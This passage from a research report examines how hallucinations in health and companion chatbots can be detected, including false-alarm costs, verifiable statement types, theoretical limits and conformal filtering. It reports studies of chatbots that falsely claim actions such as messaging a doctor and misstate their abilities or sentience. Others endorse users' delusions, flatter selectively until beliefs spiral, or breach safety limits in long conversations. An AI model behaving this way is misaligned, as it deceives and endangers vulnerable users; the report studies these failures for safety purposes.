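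New facts can also raise the false-alarm rate. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger tested their reference checkers on real papers from 2024 and 2025, many of them newer than the checkers' training data. GPT-5.1's false-alarm rate rose from 41% to 76%, apparently because it treated unfamiliar papers as fabricated. The rate showed almost no change for two newer Claude models, but those papers may have been in their training data. A detector that relies on what it learned in training could likewise flag a true statement about a recently approved drug as a hallucination.

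Detection is also less accurate with longer material. In Chen and colleagues' tests, a judge's F1 fell from 0.71 when the supplied passages were under 1,000 characters to 0.62 when they were over 5,000. The trained detector's F1 fell from 0.73 to 0.50. Patient records and long conversations can easily exceed 5,000 characters.

Much less is known about how well detection works in new languages. Hussain and Kantarcioglu worked only in English, as did Valjakka and colleagues. The earlier finding that models' stated confidence is much less reliable in African languages gives reason to expect worse detection, but it concerns only one kind of signal.

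A detector's false-alarm rate can change even when its users change nothing. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger ran Claude Opus 4.7 on the same references in May and September 2026, through an outside company's servers, and its false-alarm rate rose from 7.2% to 15.4%. In a smaller test, rewording the prompt moved a model's false-alarm rate by 10 to 37 percentage points, though the ranking of the models barely changed. Test scores therefore seem more useful for choosing between detectors than for predicting how many false alarms the chosen detector will raise.

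### Where to set the threshold

Lowering a detector's threshold catches more hallucinations and raises more false alarms. Suppose a missed hallucination costs M, a false alarm costs F, and p is the chance that a particular reply contains a hallucination. If a flag prevents all the harm, flagging is worthwhile when

p × M > (1 − p) × F.

In the mental-health example, about 6% of the flagged replies contain hallucinations (133, against 2,004 false alarms). Flagging them as a group is worthwhile only if missing a hallucination is at least 15 times as bad as raising a false alarm.

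The best detector depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, so it isn't always the one with the best precision. Out of 10,000 references with 200 bad ones, Gemini 2.5 Pro would catch about 95 and raise 490 false alarms. Claude Sonnet 4.6 would catch about 183 and raise 1,578, or about 12 extra false alarms for each extra catch. That makes Claude the better choice for someone who considers a miss 50 times as bad as a false alarm, but not for someone who considers it five times as bad.

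A false alarm can harm a person in distress. Suppose someone writes that they can't cope, and the chatbot drafts a sound reply that includes a crisis line. If the detector flags the reply and the system withholds it, the person gets a stock notice just after saying something very hard to say. They may take it as a rejection, or close the app without ever seeing the number. A warning label is milder, but it could make them doubt good advice. A miss can be just as serious, for example if an unflagged reply contains the false claim that it's safe to stop an antidepressant overnight. Hussain and colleagues did not measure either kind of harm, and without such measurements any ratio of M to F is a guess.

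False alarms also add up over a conversation. If the false-alarm rate is 20% and errors are independent, a conversation with ten accurate replies has about a 90% chance of at least one false alarm. At a false-alarm rate of 1.35%, the chance is about 13%.

How much harm a false alarm does depends heavily on what the flag triggers. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), a paper on defences against impersonation, points out that more false alarms may be justified when a flag prompts a callback before a large money transfer than when it blocks routine calls. In a health chatbot, the equivalent of the callback might be a second check on one sentence about a dose, which delays the user by a few seconds, while withholding the whole reply is more like blocking the call.

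The same paper suggests checking only at high-stakes moments, because this can raise the base rate. If 10% of replies that recommend a dose contained a hallucination, and the example detector's recall and false-alarm rate stayed the same, 27% of its flags on those replies would be right. But the system would miss falsehoods elsewhere, and high-stakes moments are much harder to identify in a conversation about someone's marriage or grief.

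### What a weak detector can still do

A detector that is too unreliable to interrupt a conversation may still help people decide which replies to review afterwards. Suppose reviewers can read only 200 of the 10,000 replies in the mental-health example. If they chose at random from all the replies, they would find about four hallucinations, compared with about 12 if they chose at random from the flagged ones. Reading all 2,137 flagged replies would uncover two thirds of the hallucinations while covering only about a fifth of the replies. A later review can't help the person who received the reply unless someone contacts them, but the company can learn from it what its chatbot gets wrong. Reviewers should also read some unflagged replies, since these contain the other 64 hallucinations.

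Tracking trends is harder than it sounds. The share of replies that a detector flags is

flag rate = false-alarm rate + (recall − false-alarm rate) × base rate.

When 1.97% of the chatbot's replies contain hallucinations, the example detector flags 21.4% of all replies. If the hallucination rate doubled, the detector would flag 22.3%. With 10,000 replies a week, that increase could easily be due to chance, but with 100,000 it would be clear.

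Drift in the detector is the bigger worry. A rise of one percentage point in its false-alarm rate would increase the flag rate about as much as a doubling of hallucinations would. An eight-point rise, like the one in Claude Opus 4.7's false-alarm rate between May and September, would look like a rise in the hallucination rate from 2% to almost 20%. Running the detector on the same human-labelled replies every week would reveal this drift. But if the company changed its chatbot, it would need people to label new replies, because the old ones would no longer represent what its users receive.

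## What would a detector check in an emotional or companion conversation?

Those calculations assume that someone can tell whether a reply is false. In a conversation about grief or a marriage, this is often impossible because there is nothing to compare the reply with. How well a detector could work therefore depends on the kind of statement it has to check.

### Sorting statements by what could verify them

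| What the statement is about | What could verify it | Who has access to that |
|---|---|---|
| The world | Medical sources, official records | Anyone |
| Earlier conversations | The saved chats | The company, and usually the user |
| The rest of the user's life | Mostly the user's own account | The user |
| Absent people | What those people say and do | Usually nobody in the conversation |
| The chatbot's identity, abilities and actions | Technical documentation, logs of the tools it used | The company |
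| The chatbot's feelings | No agreed test | Nobody |
| Interpretations and predictions | Later events, if anything | Nobody yet |

In a made-up example, a woman tells a companion chatbot that she is sleeping badly and that her sister hasn't phoned since their mother's funeral. The chatbot replies: "Grief often disturbs sleep. You told me last week that you'd stopped taking your antidepressant. Your sister resents you. I've messaged your doctor, because I'm worried about you. Once you and your sister talk, you'll feel like yourself again."

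| Sentence | Reference | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Grief often disturbs sleep | Medical sources agree | Supported |
| You'd stopped taking your antidepressant | In the saved chat, she said she was thinking of stopping | Contradicted |
| Your sister resents you | The user's account, which mentions only the missing phone calls | Unsupported |
| I've messaged your doctor, because I'm worried about you | The tool log contains no message, and no test exists for the worry | Contradicted (the message), no verdict (the worry) |
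| You'll feel like yourself again | None yet | No verdict |

A fact-checker with web access could check only the sentence about sleep, which is the least likely to do harm. The claim about the doctor is probably the most dangerous, because the woman may believe that help is coming and not call anyone herself.

The claim about the sister would be just as hard to check if the woman had made it herself. A reply that repeated it would be faithful to the conversation, but the woman might have misread her sister. A more careful reply would be "From what you describe, she may be hurt", which isn't a hallucination because it expresses doubt. A detector could look for this difference without any information about the sister, by checking whether the reply states as fact something that nobody in the conversation could know.

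### What the company's own logs can settle

Checking a reply against earlier chats is much like checking a hospital summary against a patient's record, so the same tools should work. But the chats show only what the woman said, which may not be true.

Claims about actions may be easier still to check. When a chatbot sends a message or sets a reminder, the software around it can log the call to an outside tool. A program could find the sentences in which the chatbot says it has done something and check the log for a matching call that succeeded. Only the company, or someone else with access to its logs, could run this check.

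There seems to be no published test of such a detector on companion chats. The nearest example comes from customer service. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), a model judge receives a set of policy facts, lists every distinct factual claim that a service agent made in a conversation, and tests each claim against those facts. An invented fee or system restriction counts as false however politely the agent phrases it. Steering the customer and leaving things out don't count as false. For a companion chatbot, the list of facts could be quite short: that it is a program with no professional licence, whom it can contact, and whether anyone at the company may read the chats. Those facts would be enough to refute the chatbot that called itself a "licensed mental health professional".

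Judges can also check for false claims about identity using the text alone. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) includes a prompt for detecting invented personal details, such as childhood memories, a family or a weekend, unless the user asked for a character with a backstory. Another prompt is used only when the user expresses love, dependence or a belief that the chatbot is sentient, and it tests whether the chatbot failed to say clearly that it is an AI. This test can catch a chatbot that never corrects the user, as well as one that makes a false statement.

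A detector that uses only the text seems to work much better for some claims than for others. For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) collected 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. A model labelled the messages, and the researchers checked a small sample by hand.

| What the judge looked for in the chatbot's messages | Share of messages flagged | Flags that most human raters confirmed |
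|---|---|---|
| Misstated its abilities or actions | 36.7% | 5 of 14 |
| Claimed or implied sentience | 21.2% | 13 of 14 |
| Said that other people admire the user | 3.6% | 0 of 2 |

If the samples are typical, about 13% of the messages misstated an ability (36.7% × 5/14) and about 20% implied sentience (21.2% × 13/14). These estimates are very rough, but they make implied sentience the more common of the two, reversing the order of the original percentages. The raters all agreed on only 12 of 20 messages about abilities, compared with 17 of 20 about sentience.

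This is the opposite of what the table of references would suggest, since a company can check what its chatbot can do but nobody can check whether it has feelings. The explanation is probably that, for sentience, the judge and the raters only had to notice that the chatbot had made the claim, because the researchers' instructions already treated it as false, whereas for abilities they had to guess from a few messages what the chatbot could really do. One user complained about the chatbot's answers on whether it had access to something: "sometimes you tell me you do, sometimes you tell me you don't". The text of the chat can't settle that question, but a log or a list of the chatbot's tools would.

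### When the user supplies the falsehood

A delusion is a belief that a person keeps despite contrary evidence. If a user says a character from their novel is real, a chatbot can agree without contradicting anything in the conversation. *AI Psychosis* (2026) gives a paraphrased exchange in which a simulated user describes an imagined person called Mira. GPT-5 replies that she feels "like someone who's been real all along", and later calls the experience "deeply, unmistakably real".

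Several of the detectors described earlier would probably not flag these replies. A faithfulness check that uses the conversation as its reference, like the one in *TEA-Bench*, finds support for them in the user's own messages. Resampling the reply may just produce more agreement, so semantic entropy could be low. Ying and colleagues' narrowly trained probes performed close to chance on sycophantic lying.

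When a chatbot agrees with a user's belief, the user can become more certain of it and return with a stronger version, which the chatbot also agrees with. *Technological folie à deux* (2025) points out that people normally use how certain a speaker sounds to decide how far to change their own minds, and that an emotional bond with a chatbot makes its replies harder to judge dispassionately.

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) models this feedback mathematically. An imaginary user starts undecided between a true belief and a false one. In each of 100 rounds, she voices one of them, with a probability equal to her confidence in it. The chatbot then draws two relevant facts and tells her one. She assumes it chose fairly and updates her confidence by Bayes' rule.

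Each fact has a 60% chance of supporting the true belief and a 40% chance of supporting the false one. A supporting fact therefore multiplies the odds of a belief by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. If a user starts at even odds and hears 12 more facts for the false belief than against it, the odds of that belief reach 1.5¹² ≈ 130 to 1, which is more than 99% confidence. The researchers call this a catastrophic spiral.

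An impartial chatbot supports the false belief in 40% of rounds. A flattering chatbot that can only state true facts picks one that agrees with the user whenever it can. When she voices the false belief, at least one of the two available facts supports it in 1 − 0.6² = 64% of rounds. Her confidence in the false belief then tends to grow, even though everything the chatbot tells her is true.

When the chatbot flattered in every round and could also invent facts, half of the simulated conversations ended in a catastrophic spiral. Restricting it to true facts lowered the risk, but even occasional flattery left the risk higher than with an impartial chatbot. Warning the user about flattery also reduced the risk but did not eliminate it. When the user had been warned, a flattering chatbot restricted to true facts was more effective at causing spirals than one that could invent them. Chandra and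 colleagues suggest this is because selective use of true facts is harder to notice than invention.

The model's settings are arbitrary, and a single yes-or-no belief is much simpler than a real person's life, so the model can't be used to estimate how often these spirals happen. It still gives strong reason to think that a perfect detector of false statements would not prevent all of them. A checker would also have to notice which true facts the chatbot had left out.

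### How often newer models agree

Many tests of this behaviour use invented users. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025), for example, has 16 simulated cases of 12 turns each, and model judges score how far the replies confirm a delusion. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) instead uses 589 excerpts from real chats by 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm. Newer models wrote the next reply at each of the user's messages, and GPT-5.1 judged each new reply. The models never saw their own earlier replies, because the excerpt always continued with the original chatbot's words.

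| Model | Endorsed a delusion | Misstated its sentience | Misstated its abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2% | 13.9% | 5.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3% | 27.3% | 19.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1% | 50.2% | 36.9% |
| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 45.4% | 36.9% |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3% | 66.2% | 66.3% |
| Original replies | 85.4% | 81.1% | 86.0% |

The researchers chose excerpts in which the original chatbot had behaved badly, so these figures are not rates for ordinary use. This selection also explains much of the gap between the new replies and the original ones. GPT-4o wrote most of the originals but did far better when the researchers ran it again. Moore and colleagues add that their test lacks the saved memories and hidden instructions of a live service, and so may understate the problem there.

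Comparing the models with each other is safer. GPT-5.4 almost never endorsed a delusion, a real improvement over GPT-4o, but it still misstated its sentience in about one reply in seven. Newer or larger models weren't always better. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro endorsed delusions in 59.8% of replies, compared with 47.7% for the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. All of these models now have successors.

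A yes-or-no verdict also fits some replies badly. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of ChatGPT, one rater noted that a GPT-5 reply "both redirected the user and reinforced its delusion in one sentence". A detector that splits replies into claims might label the redirection and the reinforcement separately, which would be more useful than averaging them.

A judge can measure agreement with delusions partly because the beliefs in these studies were so implausible. Some of the 19 people in the chat-log study thought they could travel faster than light or see into the future, and a judge can check such claims against general knowledge. Even so, a majority of human raters confirmed only 9 of its 12 flags for endorsing a delusion. The same method would be much weaker with a user who says that a colleague is plotting against them or that their husband is having an affair, because these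 things do happen. The judge has only the user's account, and a reply that calls the suspicion a delusion could be just as false as one that endorses it.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) give a partial answer in *When Seekers Are Hard to Help*. They asked eight experienced counsellors to play difficult clients with Chinese-language support chatbots. The counsellors complained that the chatbots agreed too much and sometimes sided with the client so strongly that they could reinforce a one-sided view. The researchers turned this into a five-point scale for "balanced emotional support", which rewards replies that acknowledge the feeling but avoid blind agreement, excessive reassurance and absolute judgements. A model judge can score this without knowing what the colleague or husband did. But the scale measures caution, so a confident reply would score badly even if it were right.

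### Failures that build up over a conversation

*The Slow Drift of Support* (Cheng, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested how long chatbots keep to safe limits when a user keeps pushing. GPT-5.2 played 50 invented patients in conversations of up to 20 turns with DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3. It also judged every reply against limits set in advance for that patient, and the conversation ended at the first breach. In one version, the patient followed a script that slowly became more demanding. In the other, GPT-5.2 adapted each message to any weakness in the last reply.

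| | Scripted patient | Adaptive patient |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations with a breach | 87.3% | 88% |
| Average turn of the first breach | 9.21 | 4.64 |
| Breaches that were promises of certainty or zero risk | 56.5% | 48.5% |

The typical failure was a sentence like "You will definitely be fine". Such a sentence often can't be judged false at the time, and a fact-checker that skips predictions would miss it. But a checker can flag the unsupported certainty without knowing how the patient will be in a month. A rule against certainty about unknowable outcomes would cover about half of the breaches.

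Some of the other failures are easier to verify. One invented patient, a recently sober father who distrusted the health system, wanted a private sponsor. Gemini agreed to strict, confidential nightly check-ins, but said in the same reply that it couldn't start a conversation or notice a missed one. A detector could check the promise of confidentiality against Google's data policy.

Cheng and colleagues argue that harm accumulates gradually and that tests of single replies miss it. However, their judge attributes each breach to one reply, so a detector reading that reply could in principle catch it. A test with a single message leaves out the conversation that led to the breach.

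The breach rates alone don't prove that the limits weakened as conversations went on. If every reply had the same 10% chance of a breach, 88% of conversations would contain one by turn 20 (1 − 0.9²⁰), and the first breach in those conversations would come at about turn 7 on average. With the scripted patient, the average first breach came later, so the risk rose during the conversation. But the scripts began with everyday talk and became harder by design, which could explain the whole rise. With the adaptive patient, the average first breach came before turn 7, which suggests that the kind of pressure matters at least as much as the number of turns. The study had no comparison group of ordinary users, and its patients were designed to provoke breaches, so its rates are weak evidence about normal use.

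Moore and colleagues tested the effect of length more directly by giving GPT-5.4 the same excerpts preceded by more of the original conversation. When a user had expressed suicidal thoughts, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1% with 350 extra messages. Only some conversations were long enough for this test, so part of the increase may come from differences between those conversations and the rest. In a separate analysis, 100 extra messages raised the rate of delusional content by about four percentage points, even after they accounted for how often earlier replies had already contained it.

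A detector for support conversations would need to be tested on long histories, though judges and trained detectors tend to become less accurate as the text gets longer. Reading only the latest exchange takes less compute, but then the detector can't tell whether "as I promised" refers to a real promise.

### What laboratories measure

OpenAI tests emotional conversations and factual accuracy separately. The mental-health and emotional-reliance tests it introduced in October 2025 measure compliance with its policies, not factual accuracy.

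OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) describes a harder version in which simulated users respond to the chatbot over a long conversation. The score is still the share of the chatbot's messages that comply with policy. GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well as its predecessor on mental health and emotional reliance, but significantly worse on self-harm. OpenAI saw no such increase in undesirable replies when it tried the model with live users. The document's separate hallucination tests use factual prompts and rely on web searches, which can't show whether a chatbot really messaged someone's doctor.

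Scoring individual replies also makes long conversations look safer than they are. If 98% of replies comply and breaches are independent, about a third of 20-reply conversations contain at least one breach (1 − 0.98²⁰). Cheng and colleagues count whole conversations, which is one reason their figures look so much worse.

In the system card for GPT-5.1, OpenAI explains that its prepared tests are close to a "worst case" and typically use very long conversations that already contain bad replies from older models, while measurements of live traffic can show how common a problem is. Neither would measure how often a chatbot invents a memory or an action unless someone labelled the invented statements.

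In its June 2026 summary of tests on Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported hallucination and sycophancy together, saying that both had markedly improved. But a model could hallucinate less on factual questions and flatter less in general while still making false claims to a grieving user. The same month, Anthropic reported some regressions in how Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 responded to users discussing suicide and self-harm, and said that new instructions in its claude.ai app had largely fixed them. In September, Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.1 on user wellbeing as part of its standard safety evaluations.

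These documents don't describe a test that combines the two by measuring how often statements in support conversations are false. Both companies have released newer models since, and may test them differently. It would be fairly easy to start a combined test with earlier chats and actions, because the companies already have the logs.

### Hallucination, flattery, role play or deception?

Researchers disagree about what to call these statements. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) uses "hallucination" for factual claims about external reality and puts claims about a model's abilities in a separate category. A narrow definition is useful in practice because it separates problems that may need different fixes. A better source may help a model that gives the wrong dose, but it may not help one that agrees with a delusion, because that model may already have the right information. Chandra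 and colleagues trace flattery to training on human feedback, since people tend to reward replies they agree with. If a company treats flattery as a factual problem, it may add a fact-checker when it needs to change the training.

Still, "I've messaged your doctor" misleads the reader just as an invented drug does, whatever produced it, and can be refuted just as firmly by checking a log. A definition that excludes such claims also leaves them out of published hallucination rates. It seems better to call them hallucinations when they are false and the chatbot presents them as fact, and to treat flattery as one possible cause. Flattery that consists of true statements or vague praise then needs a separate measure.

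Others call some of these claims deception. *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI* (2026) places a chatbot at its third level if it claims humanlikeness, agency and selfhood, and at the first if it corrects the user and is open about the illusion. "Deception" suggests an intention, which is hard to establish for a language model, though the company behind it can have one. *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) gives the example of Replika, a companion chatbot whose owners market it as an "empathetic friend" that "cares", while stating on a subpage of their website that it "is not a sentient being". A detector that reads only the chats would miss that contradiction.

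A chatbot's claims about its own feelings are the hardest to label. Moore and colleagues treat claims to emotions or consciousness as misrepresentation, which is sensible when they feed someone's delusion. But Anthropic's document on Claude Sonnet 5 includes an assessment of the model's welfare, with findings about its "affect" during training. Without an agreed test for feelings, a detector can flag "I'm worried about you" as unverifiable, but it can't show that the claim is false.

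Role play has the strongest case for an exemption, because a user who asks for a pirate knows that the pirate isn't real. But Moore and colleagues describe a person who began by writing fiction with a chatbot and came to believe that it was a sentient version of one of the characters. A chatbot may also treat a conversation as fiction when the user doesn't. When one user talked about AI sentience, Qwen3.5-397B wrote in its reasoning that it shouldn't claim to be sentient "in a scientific sense", but that within the narrative it was alive through the user's love. An exemption for role play should therefore last only while the user is still playing, which a detector can judge only from the user's words.

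## Is reliable detection possible in principle?

Even if every statement were plainly true or false, a detector might not be able to tell them apart. Researchers have proved that some kinds of detector must fail, but these proofs apply to detectors with very little information, and none rules out a detector good enough to use. Researchers have also proved that other kinds can succeed, but those proofs depend on conditions that would be hard to meet with a health chatbot.

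### Learning from true statements alone

Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, describe detection as a game. It starts from a list of possible worlds, each defined by the statements that are true in it. An opponent secretly picks the real world and shows the detector statements that are true in it, one at a time. They can come in any order and repeat, but every true statement must eventually appear. The detector can also check whether the chatbot would make any particular statement. After each true statement it is shown, the detector guesses whether the chatbot hallucinates, meaning that it would make at least one false statement. The detector succeeds if all its guesses are correct from some point on, however late.

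Suppose a chatbot tells people that every whole number of milligrams is a safe daily dose of some made-up drug. In reality, there is either a highest safe dose or no limit at all. The detector sees only true statements, such as "3 mg is safe". The opponent can defeat any detector as follows:

1. Show "1 mg is safe" over and over. If 1 mg is the highest safe dose, this is the whole truth, so a successful detector must eventually flag the chatbot.
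2. Once it does, show "2 mg is safe" over and over. If the limit is 2 mg, the detector must eventually flag the chatbot here too.
3. Continue with 3 mg, 4 mg and so on, forever.

Every dose now appears at some point, exactly as it would if the drug had no limit. If there were no limit, the chatbot would always be right, so a detector that keeps flagging it fails. A detector that stops flagging at some step also fails, because the opponent can stay at that step and make that dose the real limit. A statement that hasn't appeared, such as "51 mg is safe", may be false or may just not have come up yet.

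Karbasi and colleagues prove that detection in this game is possible exactly when a learner could work out the real world from the same examples. If it can, a detector only has to compare the chatbot's statements with that world. Conversely, a learner can use a detector to find the real world. The learner discards every candidate world that lacks an example seen so far. For each remaining candidate, it runs the detector on an imaginary chatbot that states everything true in that candidate. Candidates that omit something true of the real world are eventually discarded, and the detector eventually flags those that include something false.

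Mark Gold introduced this identification problem in 1967. Dana Angluin showed in 1980 that a learner can solve it exactly when each world has a finite set of telltale statements that no smaller world inside it contains in full. The world with no dose limit has no such set, because any finite list of safe doses also fits a drug with a limit. According to *A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit* (2025), identification is impossible for most of the standard families of formal languages.

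Karbasi and colleagues' example doesn't illustrate their theorem. They take the worlds to be the multiples of 1, of 2, of 3 and so on, and conclude that no detector can work. But a detector does exist, because the greatest common divisor of the numbers seen so far eventually settles on the number that defines the right world. The mistake doesn't affect the proof.

The game also requires one verdict on everything a chatbot might write, whereas most detectors judge one answer at a time. True examples are enough for judging single statements, but only in a useless sense. A detector can flag every statement that hasn't yet appeared among the examples. It will eventually be right about each statement, but it wrongly flags every true statement until that statement appears.

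### What labelled errors change

In a second version of the game, the opponent shows every possible statement, true or false, with a correct label, which makes detection always possible. The detector flags the chatbot as soon as it finds a statement labeled "false" that the chatbot would make. If the highest safe dose is 50 mg, "51 mg is safe" eventually appears with that label. If there is no limit, no statement of this kind is ever labeled "false", and the detector correctly never flags the chatbot.

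This supports the use of experts' labels, but the proof assumes that experts never make a mistake and eventually label every statement. Hussain and colleagues had 87 hallucinated counselling replies, and clinicians often disagree about such replies. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many labelled errors a detector needs and whether it could still work if some labels were wrong.

They also call expert feedback "fundamentally necessary", which goes further than their proof. A detector that could look up whether any statement is true would succeed without labelled errors, by checking statements one by one. Web search and patient records partly allow this, though they can be incomplete or wrong. A detector also needs no labelled errors if the list of possible worlds is finite.

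Karbasi and colleagues argue that real detection must be even harder than their game, because the game leaves out complications such as errors in the training data. But the game is much harder in one respect, because a single false statement among infinitely many counts as hallucination. They suggest asking instead whether the density of false statements exceeds some limit, which would be more useful for a health service. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) makes a similar change to the theory of generating text. It limits how often a model errs instead of requiring the errors to stop, but its theorems don't settle the question for detectors.

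### Generating valid text and recognising it

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, connect hallucination to a classification problem they call "Is-It-Valid". Half the items in this test are valid texts from the training distribution, and half are errors chosen at random. Any language model can serve as the classifier. If V is the set of valid texts and E the set of plausible errors, the classifier accepts a text when the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors. The researchers prove that

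rate of generated errors ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here δ measures miscalibration, the gap between the total probability the model assigns to the accepted texts and the total the training distribution assigns to them.

The factor of 2 is easiest to see with errors that the classifier accepts. Each makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model generates it with a probability above 1/|E|, more than twice as much. For valid texts that the classifier rejects, the argument relies on calibration. A calibrated model gives all rejected texts, valid or not, about the same total probability as the training data does. Valid texts can contribute at most |V|/|E| to that total, so errors make up the rest.

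Birthdays are a good example because no pattern predicts them. When questions are included, the |V|/|E| term becomes 2/364, since each person has two valid answers (the right date and "I don't know") and 364 wrong ones. If the misclassification rate is 10% and δ is close to zero, the model must get at least 2 × 10% − 2/364, or about 19%, of its answers wrong. The researchers also show that, in a simplified setting, the hallucination rate is at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) had already proved a similar bound without questions or "I don't know".

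None of this shows that detection is impossible. The theorem implies that a calibrated model must make errors if its own probabilities are poor at separating valid texts from random errors. But an outside detector can use other information. For example, if a model invents references, the detector can identify them by checking a database of publications.

A classifier that scores well on the Is-It-Valid test can still be a poor detector. Suppose a model always gives the same wrong birthday for someone, and a classifier accepts that date but rejects the other 363 wrong ones. The classifier misses only 1 in 364 randomly chosen wrong dates, but it misses every error the model actually makes about this person's birthday.

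The bound applies to models trained only to predict the next word, which tend to be well calibrated. Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is not inevitable for all models, contrary to a common claim. A system could answer a fixed set of questions from a database, use a calculator for arithmetic and reply "I don't know" to everything else. It would never hallucinate, but it would be of little use to someone describing an unusual symptom.

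*Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (Guo and Li, 2026) identifies a drawback of this solution. The paper studies a model with limited memory that must tell random facts from plausible non-facts. Even with perfect data and training, the optimal strategy gives some non-facts high confidence instead of abstaining. The model could avoid these errors with more memory, or by becoming less confident about some true facts. A detector therefore can't fully separate facts from non-facts using the model's confidence, however well the company trains the model. The proof covers an idealised closed world of facts with no pattern, and it doesn't limit a detector that can consult an outside database.

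### Tests that reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues also argue that the way researchers grade models rewards guessing. Most popular tests give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with even a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". They suggest subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer and stating this rule in the question, so that answering raises the expected score only if the model's confidence is above t. If t is 75%, the penalty is 3 points. A model that is 60% sure would then have an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points from answering, so it should abstain.

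A later version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), tested a simple consistency check on 4,326 short factual questions. Each model answered every question twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't. The shares of wrong answers below are derived from the published scores.

| Model | Correct, before and after the check | Wrong, before and after the check |
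|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71%, 61% | 28%, 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49%, 42% | 44%, 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49%, 36% | 47%, 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37%, 34% | 30%, 20% |

The check eliminated about two thirds of the wrong answers from three of the models and a third of Claude's, yet all four would rank lower on a leaderboard that counts only correct answers. These models have since been replaced, but the incentive to guess doesn't depend on the model. Web search doesn't remove it either, because guessing still raises the expected score when a search finds nothing. The argument explains why models guess when they could abstain, but it doesn't show that anyone can detect the guesses. A second answer had failed to expose most of the errors that remained in this test.

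### When two cases look the same

A theorem in *SIFT* (2026) gives a more general reason why some errors go undetected. The paper is about whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer, but the proof applies equally to hallucination. A detector's score depends only on what the detector observes, so if two cases produce identical observations, they get identical scores and no threshold can separate them.

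This is why uncertainty measures miss many repeated errors, and why a better formula wouldn't help.

The same applies to facts about the user. Suppose two people send identical messages about back pain, and one has kidney disease but doesn't mention it. The reply "Ibuprofen is a good choice for you" may be right for one and dangerous for the other. A detector that reads only the text must give the same result in both cases. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their theory leaves out this kind of hidden context.

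*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) shows how much a detector can gain from extra information. Llama 3.1 8B answered questions that paired facts about scientists, and it often failed even when it could state each fact separately. Across all the questions, six detectors that used the model's uncertainty or probed its internal activity had AUROCs between 0.53 and 0.66. MiniCheck, which could read the scientists' profiles, scored 0.81 in one version and 0.99 in another. But on the questions where the model knew both facts, the weaker version scored 0.72, below the best probe's 0.73. A detector's accuracy can therefore depend as much on how it uses a source as on whether it has one.

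### Removing claims to meet a guarantee

Conformal methods remove enough doubtful claims that a chosen share of answers should contain no false ones, but they don't try to identify every false claim. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, split each answer into claims and score how likely each claim is to be true. The scores can come from any method, such as asking the model again and counting how often the claim reappears. They then use a calibration set of human-labeled answers to choose the score below which claims are removed.

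Suppose a company will accept a false claim in at most 20% of its filtered answers, and people have labelled nine calibration answers. For each answer, the company records the highest score of any false claim, or 0 if there is none. In order, the nine values are

0, 0.15, 0.20, 0.35, 0.40, 0.55, 0.60, 0.70, 0.90.

With n calibration answers and an accepted failure rate of α, the cutoff is value number (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Here that is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the cutoff is 0.70, and the system keeps only claims that score higher. The earlier reply about ibuprofen might get these scores:

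| Claim | Score | Kept? |
|---|---|---|
| Ibuprofen relieves back pain | 0.95 | Yes |
| Aspirin can cause stomach bleeding | 0.88 | Yes |
| Adults can take up to 1,200 mg a day without a prescription | 0.85 | Yes |
| Ibuprofen does not cause stomach bleeding | 0.45 | No |
| A 2021 trial found that ibuprofen works faster than physiotherapy | 0.30 | No |

The guarantee holds because the new answer also has a highest false score. If the new answer resembles the other nine, that score is equally likely to fall in any of the ten places when all ten scores are ranked. It therefore has at least an 8 in 10 chance of being no higher than the cutoff, in which case the filter removes every false claim.

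With a stricter target, the system removes more claims. At 10%, the cutoff would be 0.90 and only the claim about back pain would remain. At 5%, the formula requires a tenth value, but there are only nine, so the system would have to remove every claim. A 5% target needs at least 19 calibration answers, and a 1% target needs at least 99.

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4, using 50 questions from each of three collections. On biographies, it raised the share of answers without a false claim from roughly 25–30% to 80% while keeping about half the claims, so one biography in five still contained an error.

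Removing claims can also make health advice worse. If the ibuprofen reply had included "Don't take this if you have kidney disease" with a score of 0.60, the filter would have deleted the warning and kept the recommendation. The answer would still count as a success if every remaining claim were true. An empty answer also counts as a success. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that strict targets often produced empty or uninformative answers, even when the model had a suitable source.

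### When the users change

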